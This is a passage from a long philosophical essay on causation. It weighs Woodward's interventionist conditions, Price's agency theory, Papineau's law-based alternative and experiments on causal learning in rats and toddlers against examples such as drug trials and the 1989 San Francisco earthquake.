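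Dawid describes his approach as close to the "agency" interpretation of causation, and lists both Price and Woodward among its sources. He treats the idea of something we can manipulate from outside as basic and doesn't define it. But researchers can use the indicator without adopting his philosophy. For example, *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) uses the indicator to turn statements such as "this is not a direct cause of that" into statements about which variables are independent of which. Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering explicit indicator variables of this kind in 1993, and says he doesn't know why Pearl largely gave them up soon afterwards.

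### Shifting a cause without cutting it off

M1 requires an intervention to take complete control of X, which is often impractical. A researcher might be able to persuade doctors to prescribe a little more of a drug, but not to ignore how ill their patients are when they do. A "soft" intervention changes a variable while leaving its usual causes in place, whereas a "hard" one cuts the variable off from them. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives completely knocking out a gene as an example of a hard intervention, and silencing it, which reduces its activity, as an example of a soft one.

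In the example with the three equations, suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each patient, and the doctor adds one unit to the usual dose whenever it lands heads. The dose is now S + D + C, where C is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Sicker patients still get more of the drug, so comparing patients on high and low doses would be as misleading as before. But the coin has nothing to do with severity. On average, patients who got heads take one more unit and are ill for one day less, which shows that the drug works.

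Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines argued in 2007 that soft interventions are enough to identify causes, and Woodward later relaxed his conditions to allow them. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes soft interventions as efficient for discovering which variables affect which, but less useful for measuring the size of the effects. In my example, the coin gives the size of the effect only because I assumed the drug works equally well for everyone.

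*SCOUT* (2026) uses soft interventions to work out causal structure even when researchers don't know which variables their experiments have altered.

### Interventions without people

None of the four conditions mentions a person. The experimenter with the second instrument and the researcher with the pills both act freely, but neither carries out an intervention. The random jolt that the radioactive atom gives the needle is an intervention. Woodward concludes that when a human act shows us what causes what, it does so because of its causes and effects, not because a human performed it or felt free doing it.

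Ordinary choices often fail to meet the conditions. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) gives the example of parents choosing a school. Richer parents are more likely to pick an expensive one, and growing up in a richer home also helps children in exams. The choice of school therefore breaks M3, and the exam results of children at expensive schools make the schools look more effective than they are. Even random assignment may not be enough. Papineau points out that being assigned a drug at random in a trial might make patients anxious, and that the anxiety could disrupt a mechanism that works in everyone else.

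Natural processes, however, can meet the conditions without anyone planning it. Suppose a storm soaks one flower bed and misses the next. The storm is an intervention on watering with respect to growth if it brings nothing else that affects the plants' growth, such as hail, and if the beds don't already differ in a way connected with where the rain fell. Chance at conception may likewise intervene on genes. Weaker changes can help too, and *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) treats differences between data sets from different places or periods as soft interventions "done by nature".

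Removing people from the definition also brings it closer to Lewis's theory, since his small miracles separate an event from its usual causes much as an intervention does. Woodward suggests that Lewis's theory works as well as it does because its rules for comparing possible worlds roughly pick out the relationships that would survive an intervention. Unlike Woodward, though, Lewis tried to state his rules without using causal terms.

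### Is the definition circular?

Woodward accepts that his own theory uses far more causal terms than the agency theories that critics called circular. In his theory, an intervention to test whether X causes Y must cause a change in X, must not cause Y by a route that bypasses X, and must not share causes with Y. He says that in one sense the critics understated their case, and he gives up on reducing causation to something else.

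He argues that the circle is harmless. To decide whether the coin and the pills amount to an intervention, the researcher must know that the coin determines who takes the drug and that nothing else about the trial affects recovery. She doesn't need to know whether the drug works, which is what she wants to find out. If she had to know that first, nobody could learn about causes from experiments. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the objection because it requires every other mechanism to stay intact, apparently including the one that connects X to Y.

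This reply answers one version of the objection, but several critics have raised another. Michael Baumgartner argued that the researcher can't establish that the coin causes patients to take the drug without first finding an intervention on the coin. She would then need another intervention to establish that the first one is an intervention, and so on forever. Henk de Regt thought Woodward's defence was acceptable for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean.

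Strandin objects that Woodward's defence concerns one pair at a time, such as this drug and recovery, whereas a theory of causation should explain what it is for anything to cause anything. If we replace the word "intervention" in the definition of a cause with the conditions it stands for, the word "cause" appears on both sides of the definition. Woodward has said that tracing the connections within a circle of concepts can be illuminating. Strandin agrees, but only if we already understand some of the concepts. If we understand none of them, he thinks it is like explaining the made-up words "bobel" and "strang" purely in terms of each other.

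Some definitions can repeat the word they define without harm. We can define a person's ancestors as her parents and the parents of any of her ancestors, because the parents give us somewhere to start. Woodward's definition has no such starting point. If we added one, for instance by taking some causal facts from physics, those facts would be causal for reasons that have nothing to do with interventions. Strandin thinks we would then suspect that the same reasons explained why all the other causal facts are causal.

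He also asks us to consider the claim that nothing has ever caused anything and every correlation is a brute fact. If that were true, there would be no interventions, because an intervention has to cause a change in X. And if no interventions were possible, Woodward's definition would imply that nothing causes anything. The definition is therefore consistent with a world without causes, whatever the statistics on smoking or drug trials look like. Allowing soft interventions doesn't change this. A principle that every correlation has a causal explanation would rule out such a world, but Woodward doesn't accept that principle.

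Strandin's arguments seem to show that Woodward has not defined causation. Woodward never claimed to offer a reduction, but he did claim to capture the full content of causal claims in terms of what would happen under interventions, and a definition that fits a world without causes doesn't do that. The theory remains useful as a guide to inference. Strandin keeps half of it, the rule that if Y changes under an intervention on X, then X causes Y. Someone who already knows that a coin toss determines who gets a drug can use this rule to find out whether the drug works.

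She still has to get her first causal knowledge from somewhere. Gijsbers and de Bruin, in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, propose that people start with a simpler notion of causation, based on their own actions, and develop the notion of an intervention from it. If so, agency would be important to how people come to understand causation without being part of its definition.

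### Can agency theorists use the same conditions?

Price accepts that a simple agency theory gets the placebo case wrong. He regards Woodward's work on the objectivity of causation as a clear advance on the 1993 paper, but thinks an agency theorist can accept it, and the comparison with colour suggests how. People learn to correct for misleading light without giving up the idea that redness has to do with how things look. Similarly, an agent can learn that handing out pills has effects besides those of the drug, and correct for them.

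This reply is reasonable, but it gives agency a smaller role. If M1 to M4 determine which acts are good tests, then a random process that meets them is as good a test as any act. Price thinks agency still matters because he denies that interventions are simply a "mind-independent natural kind". He argues that which changes count as interventions depends partly on what an agent can know before she acts and what she takes to be under her control.

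Price finds some support for this in Woodward's book. Woodward asks why we don't blame a patient's death on a stranger in a distant city who failed to turn up with antibiotics. He answers that we don't treat the stranger's arrival as a serious possibility, and he admits that which possibilities we take seriously depends partly on our interests and beliefs. The same answer would explain why hardly anyone blames a stranger across town for the death of an unwatered plant. Woodward sees this dependence as a small subjective element in an otherwise objective theory, whereas Price sees it as an everyday example of how causal judgements depend on a point of view.

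One can also argue that the two camps were never far apart, because interventionists rely on human agency too. This is more plausible if agency is understood in a broad sense, inspired by Collingwood, that covers more than what particular people can do. Woodward compares an intervention to an ideal experiment, which fits this reading because experiments are things people do. However, the comparison explains where the idea of an intervention came from, and we can apply the four conditions to a radioactive atom without imagining an experimenter.

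### Papineau's alternative

Papineau thinks that both camps start in the wrong place. In the 1990s he hoped to reduce causation to correlations alone, but he now considers this a mistake. One reason is that the birth control pill causes blood clots in one way and prevents them in another. If these effects cancelled out, the pill and clots would be uncorrelated despite the causal links. Correlations can also appear without any causal link. Bread prices in London and water levels in Venice have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, but neither affects the other.

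Papineau now bases causation on laws that underlie the correlations. These laws form an ordered set of equations in which each quantity depends only on earlier ones and on a leftover term, and the leftover terms are probabilistically independent of each other. His thesis is that X causes Y if and only if Y descends from X in such a structure. Because the independence is probabilistic, this condition can be stated without mentioning causes, agents or interventions.

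In the original equations for the flower bed, the leftover terms are U, for drainage, and V, for seed quality, which we can suppose are independent. The shortcut leaves moisture out of the growth equation, so its leftover terms are U and 3U + V, which are correlated because both contain U. Papineau's thesis therefore favours the original equations, in which moisture causes growth, without requiring us to imagine an intervention such as drying the soil with a fan.

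The same test gives causation a direction. Papineau's example is a set of equations in which weight and anxiety each raise blood pressure. We can rearrange the equations so that weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure, and they will be just as accurate. But if the leftover terms were independent in the original equations, they won't be in the rearranged ones.

On this view, interventions are useful but not fundamental. Randomising a treatment separates it from the other causes of the outcome, so the simple correlation in a trial matches the treatment's real influence. Papineau thinks this is a fact about how to measure causes and not about what they are. He also asks why Woodward kept causal terms in his definition. If causation is correlation under an intervention, and patterns of correlation can often identify the other causes that an intervention must avoid, Woodward could have tried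 to remove them all. But he would have faced the problems that made Papineau abandon the correlational theory, and Papineau suspects that cancelling effects are already a problem for Woodward.

Papineau's account assumes deterministic laws, but quantum mechanics is not deterministic on most interpretations. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles can show correlations that no common cause in their source could fully explain. Papineau replies that such correlations survive only under carefully controlled conditions, and that large-scale events behave as if the laws were deterministic. He also admits that people can construct equations that have independent leftover terms but get the causes wrong. He would exclude these equations on other grounds, for example because they aren't genuine laws or don't fit into larger structures of the same kind.

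Papineau's account also makes causation depend on large-scale patterns, much as the behaviour of heat does. Imagine a world with only two hard particles, one of which hits the other and makes it move. Most people would say that the collision causes the movement, and an interventionist could agree, because changing one particle's path would change what happens to the other. Papineau holds that such a world is impossible, even if we can conceive of it.

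## Rats and toddlers: does causal thinking begin with acting?

Agency theorists say that we get the idea of a cause from doing things, and Gijsbers and de Bruin give our own actions a similar role in their defence of interventionism. This is a claim about psychology, so experiments can test it. Followers of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hold a similar view. Meltzoff (2007) explains in *Infants' causal learning* that they think young infants learn little by only watching, and that moving things themselves is critical. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (2022) describes a broader theory that infants at first understand causes only where a living agent acts on its surroundings.

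Woodward, whom Price quotes at length, distinguishes three kinds of agent. The simplest learns only that its own acts have regular effects. It may know that fruit falls when it shakes a branch, but not that the same thing happens when another animal shakes it. A more advanced agent understands that the same relation holds when others act. An agent with "a fully causal viewpoint" understands that the relation can hold even when nobody acts. It could watch the wind bring down fruit and then shake the branch itself.

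Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who study apes, doubted in 1997 that any ape could do this. *Just do it?* (Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues, 2009) quotes their prediction that most primatologists "would be astounded" to see it.

### The rat and the lever

Rats seemed to do something nearly as impressive in *Causal reasoning in rats* (2006), a paper in *Science*. Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann trained 32 rats for six days (*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, 2006). A light came on and was followed by a tone on some trials and by sugar water on others, so it was related to the tone and the sugar water as air pressure is to the barometer and the storm. On a third kind of trial, a different sound came at the same time as the sugar water.

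The experimenters then put levers in the cages. When one rat pressed its lever, the tone sounded, and a rat in the next cage heard it at the same moment, regardless of what that second rat was doing. A rat that only hears the tone has some reason to think that the light has been on, and so to check the feeder, but a rat that produced the tone does not. Similarly, a woman who turns a barometer's needle to "low" herself has no reason to expect a storm.

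The rats behaved as this reasoning predicts. Blaisdell and colleagues analysed 23 rats, having excluded nine because of poor learning or faulty equipment. Rats put their noses in the feeder less often when they had produced the tone than when they had only heard it. For the sound that had been paired with food, it made no difference whether the rats had produced it or only heard it. But the comparison between the two sounds, on which the argument depends, only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

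A second experiment used 40 rats and gave less support. Half learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. A rat that produces the tone should now expect food, because the tone starts the chain. As predicted, rats trained on the chain visited the feeder equally often whether they produced the tone or only heard it. But among rats that pressed for the tone, those trained on the chain visited no more often than those trained on the original arrangement, although only the chain-trained rats had reason to expect food.

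Critics soon offered a simpler explanation. A rat that has just pressed a lever is busy with it, so it has less time for the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that rats visited the feeder often after pressing for the other sound, and that rats that produced the tone pressed the lever about as often as rats that only heard it (an average of 21 presses against 19). But these were totals for the whole session, and the objection concerns what the rats did while the tone was playing.

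Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, therefore repeated the experiments and recorded lever presses during the sounds. The more the rats pressed, the less they visited the feeder. Producing the sound also reduced feeder visits in the control conditions, where causal reasoning gives no grounds for a reduction. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, appeal to the Victorian psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. They admit that the competition between lever and feeder doesn't prove that rats can't reason about causes. A rat pressing the lever can't visit the feeder at the same time, but it may still know that a sound it produced itself doesn't signal food.

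The most detailed replication counts against both explanations. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, tested 20 rats and recorded each one's position every tenth of a second. They replicated the main effect, in which rats that produced the tone visited the feeder less while it played. But in the ten seconds before they touched the lever, these rats had visited the feeder more than the others. They were also at least as likely as the others to be on the far side of the cage during the tone, which is odd if they were busy with the lever.

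Bowers and Timberlake think the rats were going through a feeding routine. A hungry rat first searches where it has found food before, then grabs and bites at anything the size of prey, such as a lever. It searches less while it is biting. The best evidence for this is that the other rats, whose levers did nothing, also visited the feeder more before touching the lever and less just afterwards, even though they had no tone to reason about.

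The feeding routine seems the best explanation so far, although the evidence for it comes from one fairly small experiment. Even if the original explanation were right, it would not show that rats' causal thinking begins with acting. The rats learned about the light, the tone and the food by observation before they got a lever. In a second paper, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) point out that the *Science* study treated the lever press no differently from any other possible cause of the tone. The rats also did not have to find a new way to produce something they had only seen happen, as Tomasello and Call's ape would have to. Bonawitz and colleagues knew of no study in which an animal had done this spontaneously.

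### The block and the plane

Bonawitz and colleagues gave children a version of the ape's problem. A wooden block slid along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a second block, called the base. A toy plane, connected to the base by an orange wire, then lit up and spun. A hidden assistant moved the block and switched on the plane, but adults who saw the display thought the contact started the plane.

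In four trials, 18 preschoolers (average age nearly four) and 18 toddlers (average age two) saw a block touch a base and a toy plane start. On the next trial the block touched the base but the plane stayed still. Sixteen children in each group looked at the plane anyway, so they had learned to expect it to start. The experimenter then gave them the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Ten of those 16 preschoolers pushed it to the base within a minute, but none of the toddlers did. When the experimenter showed the toddlers most of the movement, 14 of them completed it, but none looked up to see whether the plane would start. The toddlers were interested in the plane, since they worked it repeatedly once someone showed them how.

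In further experiments, new groups of toddlers saw the display under different conditions. The table gives the number who looked at the plane after moving the block themselves, out of those who had learned to predict the plane and did move the block. (In the second row, the experimenters didn't test prediction.)

| What the toddlers saw or heard | Looked at the plane |
|---|---|
| Block moves by itself | 0 of 14 |
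| Block moves by itself and the plane never fails | 1 of 14 |
| A person's hand moves the block | 13 of 16 |
| Block moves by itself, then a hand moves it once and the plane fails | 9 of 16 |
| Block moves by itself, with the plane fixed directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
| Block moves by itself, and an adult says "the block can make it go" | 18 of 32 |
| Block moves by itself, and an adult talks about it without causal words | 1 of 16 |

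The third and fourth rows fit the agency theory well. In the fourth, the toddlers never saw a person start the plane, yet seeing someone try once was enough for more than half of them. But the fifth row is a problem for the view that toddlers recognise causes only where someone acts. Nobody touched the block, yet most of the toddlers expected their own push to work once there was no wire between the base and the plane. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Doreen Thompson and James Russell, 14-month-olds who had seen a cloth apparently move by itself, carrying a toy, later pushed the cloth to move the toy.

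Bonawitz and colleagues offered two explanations for their results. Toddlers may keep what they can predict separate from what they can do, and only later combine the two into one idea of a cause, perhaps with the help of words like "make". Or they may have the adult idea from the start but apply it to very few things.

In *Giving the Giggles*, Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012) tried to decide between these readings by changing the effect. In one condition the self-moving block again started a plane, and 5 of 15 toddlers looked at the plane after moving the block. In another, the block's contact with the base made a puppet laugh, and all 15 looked at the puppet. When the puppet laughed before each trial with the plane, only 6 of 15 looked at the plane, so the puppet's appeal wasn't the reason. When the puppet wore a blindfold and sat behind a wall, so it couldn't have seen the block, 5 of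 15 looked at the puppet.

If toddlers could connect prediction with action only when an agent started things, they should have failed with the puppet too. The result favours the second reading, on which two-year-olds have a general idea of a cause but don't understand what a wire does. But the puppet was still a kind of agent, even if it was the one affected, so the experiment didn't remove agents altogether. Fewer toddlers also failed with the plane than before. Seven of 18 pushed the block to the base without a prompt, compared with none of 16 in the original experiment.

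Toddlers may also imagine a person where they can't see one. In *Mind the Gap* (Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012), toddlers who saw a block emerge already moving inferred that someone was hidden behind the screen, and then cared whether the block touched the thing it seemed to affect. When they saw the block start by itself, they cared about contact only if an adult described the events in causal words. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, toddlers saw a light come on for no visible reason, then watched an experimenter press a button. Eleven of 16 looked to see whether the light would come on again, compared with 4 of 16 who had already seen a person turn it on. So two-year-olds seem to think that an unexplained event has a cause, and to readily believe that the cause is a person's action.

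### Learning causes by watching people

In 2012, Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik studied whether children can learn what causes what by watching other people. *Learning Cause-and-Effect*, from Meltzoff's laboratory, I-LABS, describes a test of this kind, in which a child who has only watched must choose which of two toys makes a machine give out marbles. According to *The case of CAUSE*, the 2012 experiments also compared objects moved by a hand with objects that moved by themselves, and young children were more likely to infer a cause when a person moved the object. Waismeyer and colleagues (2015) continued this work with two-year-olds. They consider the ability to design a new action the best test of whether a learner has found a cause and not just a correlation.

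Children also notice the order of events. In *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023), an adult did one thing to a puzzle box, such as spinning a dial, a sticker came out, and the adult then did something else, such as pushing a button. When the 41 children in the first experiment got a turn, they were more likely to try the action that had come before the sticker. Another 42 children did the same even when the earlier action was further from the dispenser than the later one. Chimpanzees can use the order of events in a similar way, according to *Chimpanzees use observed temporal directionality to learn novel causal relations*.

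Children are therefore agents of Woodward's second kind by the age of two, and probably by one. It is less clear whether they were ever agents of the first kind, who understand only their own acts. Liu and colleagues (2019) showed films of a person reaching for things to 152 infants too young to reach for objects themselves. When the person's touch changed the object's state, three-month-olds looked longer if the hand had taken a roundabout path, as if they had expected an efficient one. They did not look longer when a short gap in space and time separated the reach from the change. These infants had expectations about what reaching achieves before they had ever done it. But they had already acted in other ways, and a baby can learn that kicking moves a mobile tied to her leg, so the experiment doesn't rule out that causal thinking begins with simpler actions.

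The step from the second kind of agent to the third seems harder, and children take it at different times with different things. A two-year-old may manage it when one object touches another but fail when a wire connects them. Most four-year-olds in the original experiment managed it with the wire too. Agents clearly help toddlers notice causes, but contact and words also help.

Woodward suggests that acting would help because people, and perhaps some animals, treat their deliberate acts as interventions by default, and treat whatever soon follows as an effect. Someone who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a light come on will usually be right to think the switch turned it on. But the habit can mislead. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a researcher who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a power cut hit the whole city, and worried that she had caused the outage.

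### What an origin in action would show

Even if every child gets the idea of a cause from doing things, as agency theorists claim, it doesn't follow that a cause must be something people can manipulate. A concept can apply to things unlike the cases from which we learned it. Many children learn to count on their fingers, but numbers also apply to collections much larger than ten. The preschoolers who pushed the block to the base had already applied the idea of a cause to an event that nobody seemed to have started. Likewise, if psychologists found that infants first learn about causes by watching things collide, interventionists wouldn't have to change their definition of a cause, because it doesn't depend on how anyone learns the concept.

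Woodward also traces our notion of a cause to our ability to change things, but he holds that the notion covers relations that would exist even if nobody could use them, or if there were no people. He thinks denying this would give humans "god-like powers", as though our ability to use a connection created it.

Price agrees that the connection between causes and action doesn't limit causes to what people can change. He thinks it explains why creatures like us have the concept of a cause, and shows that the concept depends on our situation. He compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on both sides of a border use the word in the same way, but each side applies it to the other, and neither is wrong. Foreigners are real, and we can count them and study where they live, but a people who had never divided themselves into groups would have no use for the word. Similarly, Price thinks that beings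 who could think but not act, like the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett, would have no use for the concept of a cause.

Woodward objects that if the world contained only correlations and we projected causal relations onto it, it would be hard to see why evolution gave us such a wasteful habit. Price answers that the same argument would count against the words "here" and "now". Which place is "here" depends on one's point of view, but a traveller with a map still needs to know which point on it is here.

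The experiments can't settle whether Price is right about the trees because, unlike the trees, rats, toddlers and even three-month-olds can all act. Even if the concept of cause comes from acting, it doesn't follow that "cause", like "foreigner", depends on the speaker's point of view. Price still needs his separate argument about agents with a reversed sense of time to show that.

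## The earthquake: causes beyond human reach

Nobody can push a continental plate the way the preschoolers could push the block they had seen start a toy plane. Menzies and Price addressed this difficulty in 1993, using the example that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. On their theory, this should mean that bringing about the friction would have been an effective way for a free agent to bring about the earthquake, but no agent has ever been able to bring about such friction.

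### Moving the plates in imagination

The simplest answer is that if an agent could move the plates, she could cause earthquakes by doing so. To make this easier to accept, we might imagine an ideal agent without human limits, much as we might imagine an ideal observer who can see colours where no human could survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest Sosa and Michael Tooley explored a counterfactual answer of this kind with some sympathy in 1993, without fully endorsing it.

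Price explains that he and Menzies rejected it because of "finkish" and "masking" cases. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when something hits it. A disposition is finkish if the conditions that should reveal it also remove it. For example, a dye might be green in the dark but turn red the moment light reaches it, so it would look red to anyone who looked. A disposition is masked if it remains but something stops it from showing. A glass in thick foam is still fragile, although it won't break if we drop it.

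Similarly, suppose an agent could increase the friction between the plates only by clamping the two sides of the fault together with machinery that also stopped the fault from slipping. Then she could not cause an earthquake by increasing the friction, although friction does cause earthquakes when nobody interferes.

Interventionists can exclude the clamps because clamping the fault affects the earthquake by a route that bypasses the friction. This breaks Woodward's second condition, so clamping isn't an intervention on friction with respect to earthquakes. An agency theorist could borrow that condition, but Woodward also objects that the counterfactual answer explains very little unless we know what situation to imagine and how to judge what would happen in it. He credits Menzies and Price with trying to tell us this.

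### From the laboratory to the fault

Menzies and Price's own answer begins with cases that people can control. Seismologists can simulate the movement of continental plates in a model and produce small slips. Menzies and Price argued that when an agent can bring about one event as a means to another, this is true because of "certain basic intrinsic features of the situation", which are not themselves causal. An intrinsic feature is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as its shape. If the fault in California shares the relevant intrinsic features with the model, we can infer that friction caused the earthquake, even though nobody could have used it to produce the earthquake.

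Gasking said only that the events out of reach must be of the same sort as events people can bring about. Menzies and Price specified that they must be similar in their intrinsic features. As Price acknowledges, this answer also seems to need a "supervenience" principle: two situations can't differ in their causal features unless they also differ in some non-causal feature. Without it, the laboratory model and the fault could match in every intrinsic respect, and friction might still cause slipping only in the model.

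Woodward objects that small models often fail to "scale up", because processes that hardly matter in the model matter a great deal in the real thing. The weight of rock is an example. If rock has a density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, its weight produces a pressure of about 2,700 × 9.8 × h pascals at a depth of h metres. At the bottom of a block 10 centimetres high, this is about 2,600 pascals, a small fraction of air pressure. Ten kilometres down, it is about 265 million pascals, or 100,000 times as much. A seismologist could therefore ignore the rock's weight in her model with almost no error, but she would be badly wrong if she ignored it when studying the fault.

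She could make up for this by squeezing the block in a press, but only because she knows that pressure affects how rock slips. She wouldn't match the colour of Californian rock, because she knows that colour makes no difference. The model must therefore resemble the fault in the features that matter causally. Woodward sees no reason to think that anyone could describe this sort of resemblance without causal terms. If nobody can, Menzies and Price have not reduced causation to agency, because their account of the earthquake relies on a causal notion that our experience of acting doesn't explain. Rosenberg had made a similar objection to Gasking's ice cap and bucket of ice.

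Menzies and Price could avoid choosing between features by requiring the model to match the fault in all of them. But size is an intrinsic feature, so only another continental plate would fully resemble a continental plate, and people can't move that one either.

Buzzoni (2014), in *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity*, defends the use of models by arguing that experiments on them differ from ordinary experiments only in degree. Every experimenter selects and idealises some aspects of reality, so applying her results outside the laboratory is always risky. She can also test whether the model resembles the fault. If the fault behaves as the model did, she has evidence that the model includes what matters. If it doesn't, she can look for something that disturbed the fault, or add a factor she left out of the model, such as temperature. Even astronomers, who can't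 touch a galaxy, can act on its light by splitting it into a spectrum.

This is a good account of how scientists discover which resemblances matter, but it doesn't show that they could describe those resemblances in non-causal terms. Buzzoni doesn't need such a description, because he holds that people can't form the concept of a cause without free action, but that the processes the concept refers to exist independently of anyone. Someone who hopes to reduce causation to something non-causal can't use his reply.

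### The inside of the Sun

Price responds to the scaling objection differently, by arguing that any problem here is also a problem for Woodward. Everyone believes that there are causes inside the Sun, in distant galaxies and in the remote past, and that they work much as causes do here, and don't run backwards, for example. Price asks how an interventionist could know this. If she relies on non-causal similarities between the Sun and things on Earth, she accepts the kind of resemblance that Woodward doubted. She might instead rely on general principles, such as the principle that moving an experiment to another place doesn't change its result, but an agency theorist can rely on them too. Price agrees that people can make mistakes when they draw inferences from models that don't scale up, and thinks they should correct these inferences as they learn more physics.

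Woodward doesn't try to reduce causation to anything else, so he can say that the Sun resembles something in a laboratory because the same causal processes occur in both. Menzies and Price could not say this in 1993 because they wanted a reductive definition. Price has since given up that aim and can now give the same answer as Woodward. The scaling objection seems to succeed against the 1993 theory but not against Price's later account of why people talk about causes.

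### One earthquake in particular

The claim about San Francisco is also about a single past event. Agency theorists have difficulty with such claims even when the events are within human reach.

Suppose Suzy throws a stone at a bottle and the bottle shatters. Anyone watching will say that her throw caused this. If Price's theory describes the rule we follow when we use causal words, onlookers should say so only if they think the bottle is more likely to shatter if they themselves bring about the throw. But that throw is over, and they can't think of it as still up to them.

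A version of the theory that dealt with kinds of events might work better, but it would count some events as causes that were not. Under this version, a throw caused a bottle to break if the bottle broke after the throw and throwing stones at bottles is a good way to break them. Suppose Billy threw a stone at the same moment as someone else, but a little less hard, and it flew through the place where the bottle had just been. His throw would count as a cause too, even though his stone never hit the bottle.

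We could try counting a throw as a cause only if the stone later hits a bottle. But if someone picked up Billy's stone half an hour later and smashed another bottle with it, Billy's throw would count as a cause of that. To exclude this case, we would have to say that the throw must make the stone hit the bottle, which is a causal description. Tracing a chain of events from throw to impact to broken glass deals better with Billy, whose stone never hit anything. It doesn't help with the squirrel that kicked a golfer's ball, because the kick made the ball less likely to go in.

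Interventionists can handle Billy and Suzy by holding one fact fixed while they change another, as they do with pregnancy and the birth control pill. Billy's stone never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same method would work if a second fault had been about to set off a similar earthquake in 1989. Reasoning by resemblance doesn't help an agency theorist in the same way, because the problem arises even with stones and bottles, which she can fully control.

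### Would there be causes without agents?

Hausman asked in 1997 whether causes and effects would differ at all if there were no agents, and whether agents could call anything they liked a cause. He also asked what feature of the world an agent's perspective "grabs on to".

Menzies and Price again compared causation with colour. We can say that sunsets were red before any creature had eyes, because we use our present standards when we describe the distant past. By the same standards, moving plates caused earthquakes before there were any people. On this account, the concept of causation depends on humans, but the events to which it applies do not.

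They also thought that different creatures would disagree less about causes than about colours. Creatures with different eyes might sort the world into entirely different colours, but an agent much weaker or stronger than a human could reason by analogy from what she could change to what she couldn't, and would recognise the same causes as we do. They suggested that only creatures like Dummett's intelligent trees, which would have no concept of a cause, would differ from us.

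This would answer most of Hausman's questions. The earthquake would have had a cause even if nobody had been there, and agents couldn't choose what to call its cause. But Price now thinks that he and Menzies underestimated how much causation could vary, and that it depends on us more than they or Woodward realised.

### Foreigners, reversed time and two wormholes

Price uses his comparison between "cause" and "foreigner" to distinguish two ways a concept can depend on its users' situation. In his terms, people on opposite sides of a border differ intramodally, because they apply "foreigner" to different people. Both groups differ extramodally from people without tribes, who couldn't use the word at all.

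Dummett's trees, which can't act, are meant to reveal an extramodal difference in the case of causation. *Perspektivistická genealogie kauzality*, an article in Czech, disagrees and argues that the distinction between cause and effect could matter even to creatures that only observe. That seems plausible, because a tree would forecast storms better if it knew that a low barometer reading is no evidence of a storm when an animal has knocked the needle.

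Price uses time-reversed agents to show that causation can also vary among creatures who act. He imagines a region of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow, the direction of time in which coffee cools and eggs break, points the other way. Agents there would remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past. If they could observe California, they would say the ground shook first and the plates came under strain afterwards. They could know about the shaking before they decided anything, but the strain would seem open to them, so they would call the shaking the cause. According to Price, they would be using the same concept as we do from a different position, as foreigners do when they call us foreign.

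His more familiar example of intramodal difference is that people vary in how seriously they take the possibility that a distant stranger might have brought antibiotics to a dying patient. But this seems a much weaker kind of dependence than in the case of time-reversed agents, who would disagree with us about more than what is worth mentioning. Buzzoni describes a camper who can't light a fire and blames the damp match, not the chemistry of its head, because dampness is easier to change. What the camper wants affects which condition he picks out, but it can't change the laws that connect damp and burning. Similarly, the patient would have lived if the stranger had come, whether or not we think this worth mentioning.

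Price's third example is about places where nobody can act. A wormhole is a hypothetical tunnel between distant parts of space and time. Suppose that two wormholes are the only links between our region and another, and that someone sends two matching clocks across, one through each wormhole, and they come out running in opposite directions in time. Which events we could use to change which others in that region would depend on the wormhole we took. Everyone on our side has the same perspective, but there are two ways to extend it to the other side and no obvious reason to prefer either. Price concludes that claims about causes in places we can't reach are always provisional, since new physics might show that we had extended our perspective wrongly.

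Price compares this with asking whether it is day or night now on a distant planet. According to relativity, the answer depends on a frame of reference, roughly an observer's state of motion, though people used to think it was clear which events there were simultaneous with events here. Someone who believes that the present is an objective feature of the universe must accept this too, or else claim that the planet has a true "now" that nobody can detect. Price thinks a realist about causation, who holds that what causes what doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, faces a similar choice. She can extend her perspective as an agency theorist does, or insist that causation beyond the wormholes has a direction that perhaps nobody can discover.

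But the realist can also reply that the distant region may have a direction of its own. If coffee cools one way there, or if joint effects of one cause tend to be correlated while independent causes of one effect don't, Papineau's theory would give causes a direction there whichever wormhole we used. One of two travellers would then arrive the wrong way round. Price assumes in his example that there may be no fact about which clock is right, but a realist doesn't have to grant this.

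Even if the region had no direction, the wormholes would cast doubt only on which events there were causes and which were effects, not on whether the events were connected. Price himself says that different agents would pick out different relations, or "the same relation in the opposite direction, at least". Neither example gives us much reason to doubt that friction caused the earthquake, because coffee cools in the same direction in San Francisco as everywhere else people have been.

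### Two kinds of realist reply

Price thinks that when agents in different situations disagree about what they could change, there is "no objective sense in which we are right and they are wrong". Buzzoni answers that we couldn't recognise a perspective as a perspective unless we could imagine leaving it. He adds that any creatures with bodies and reason could in principle settle their disagreements, because they would be dealing with the same reality.

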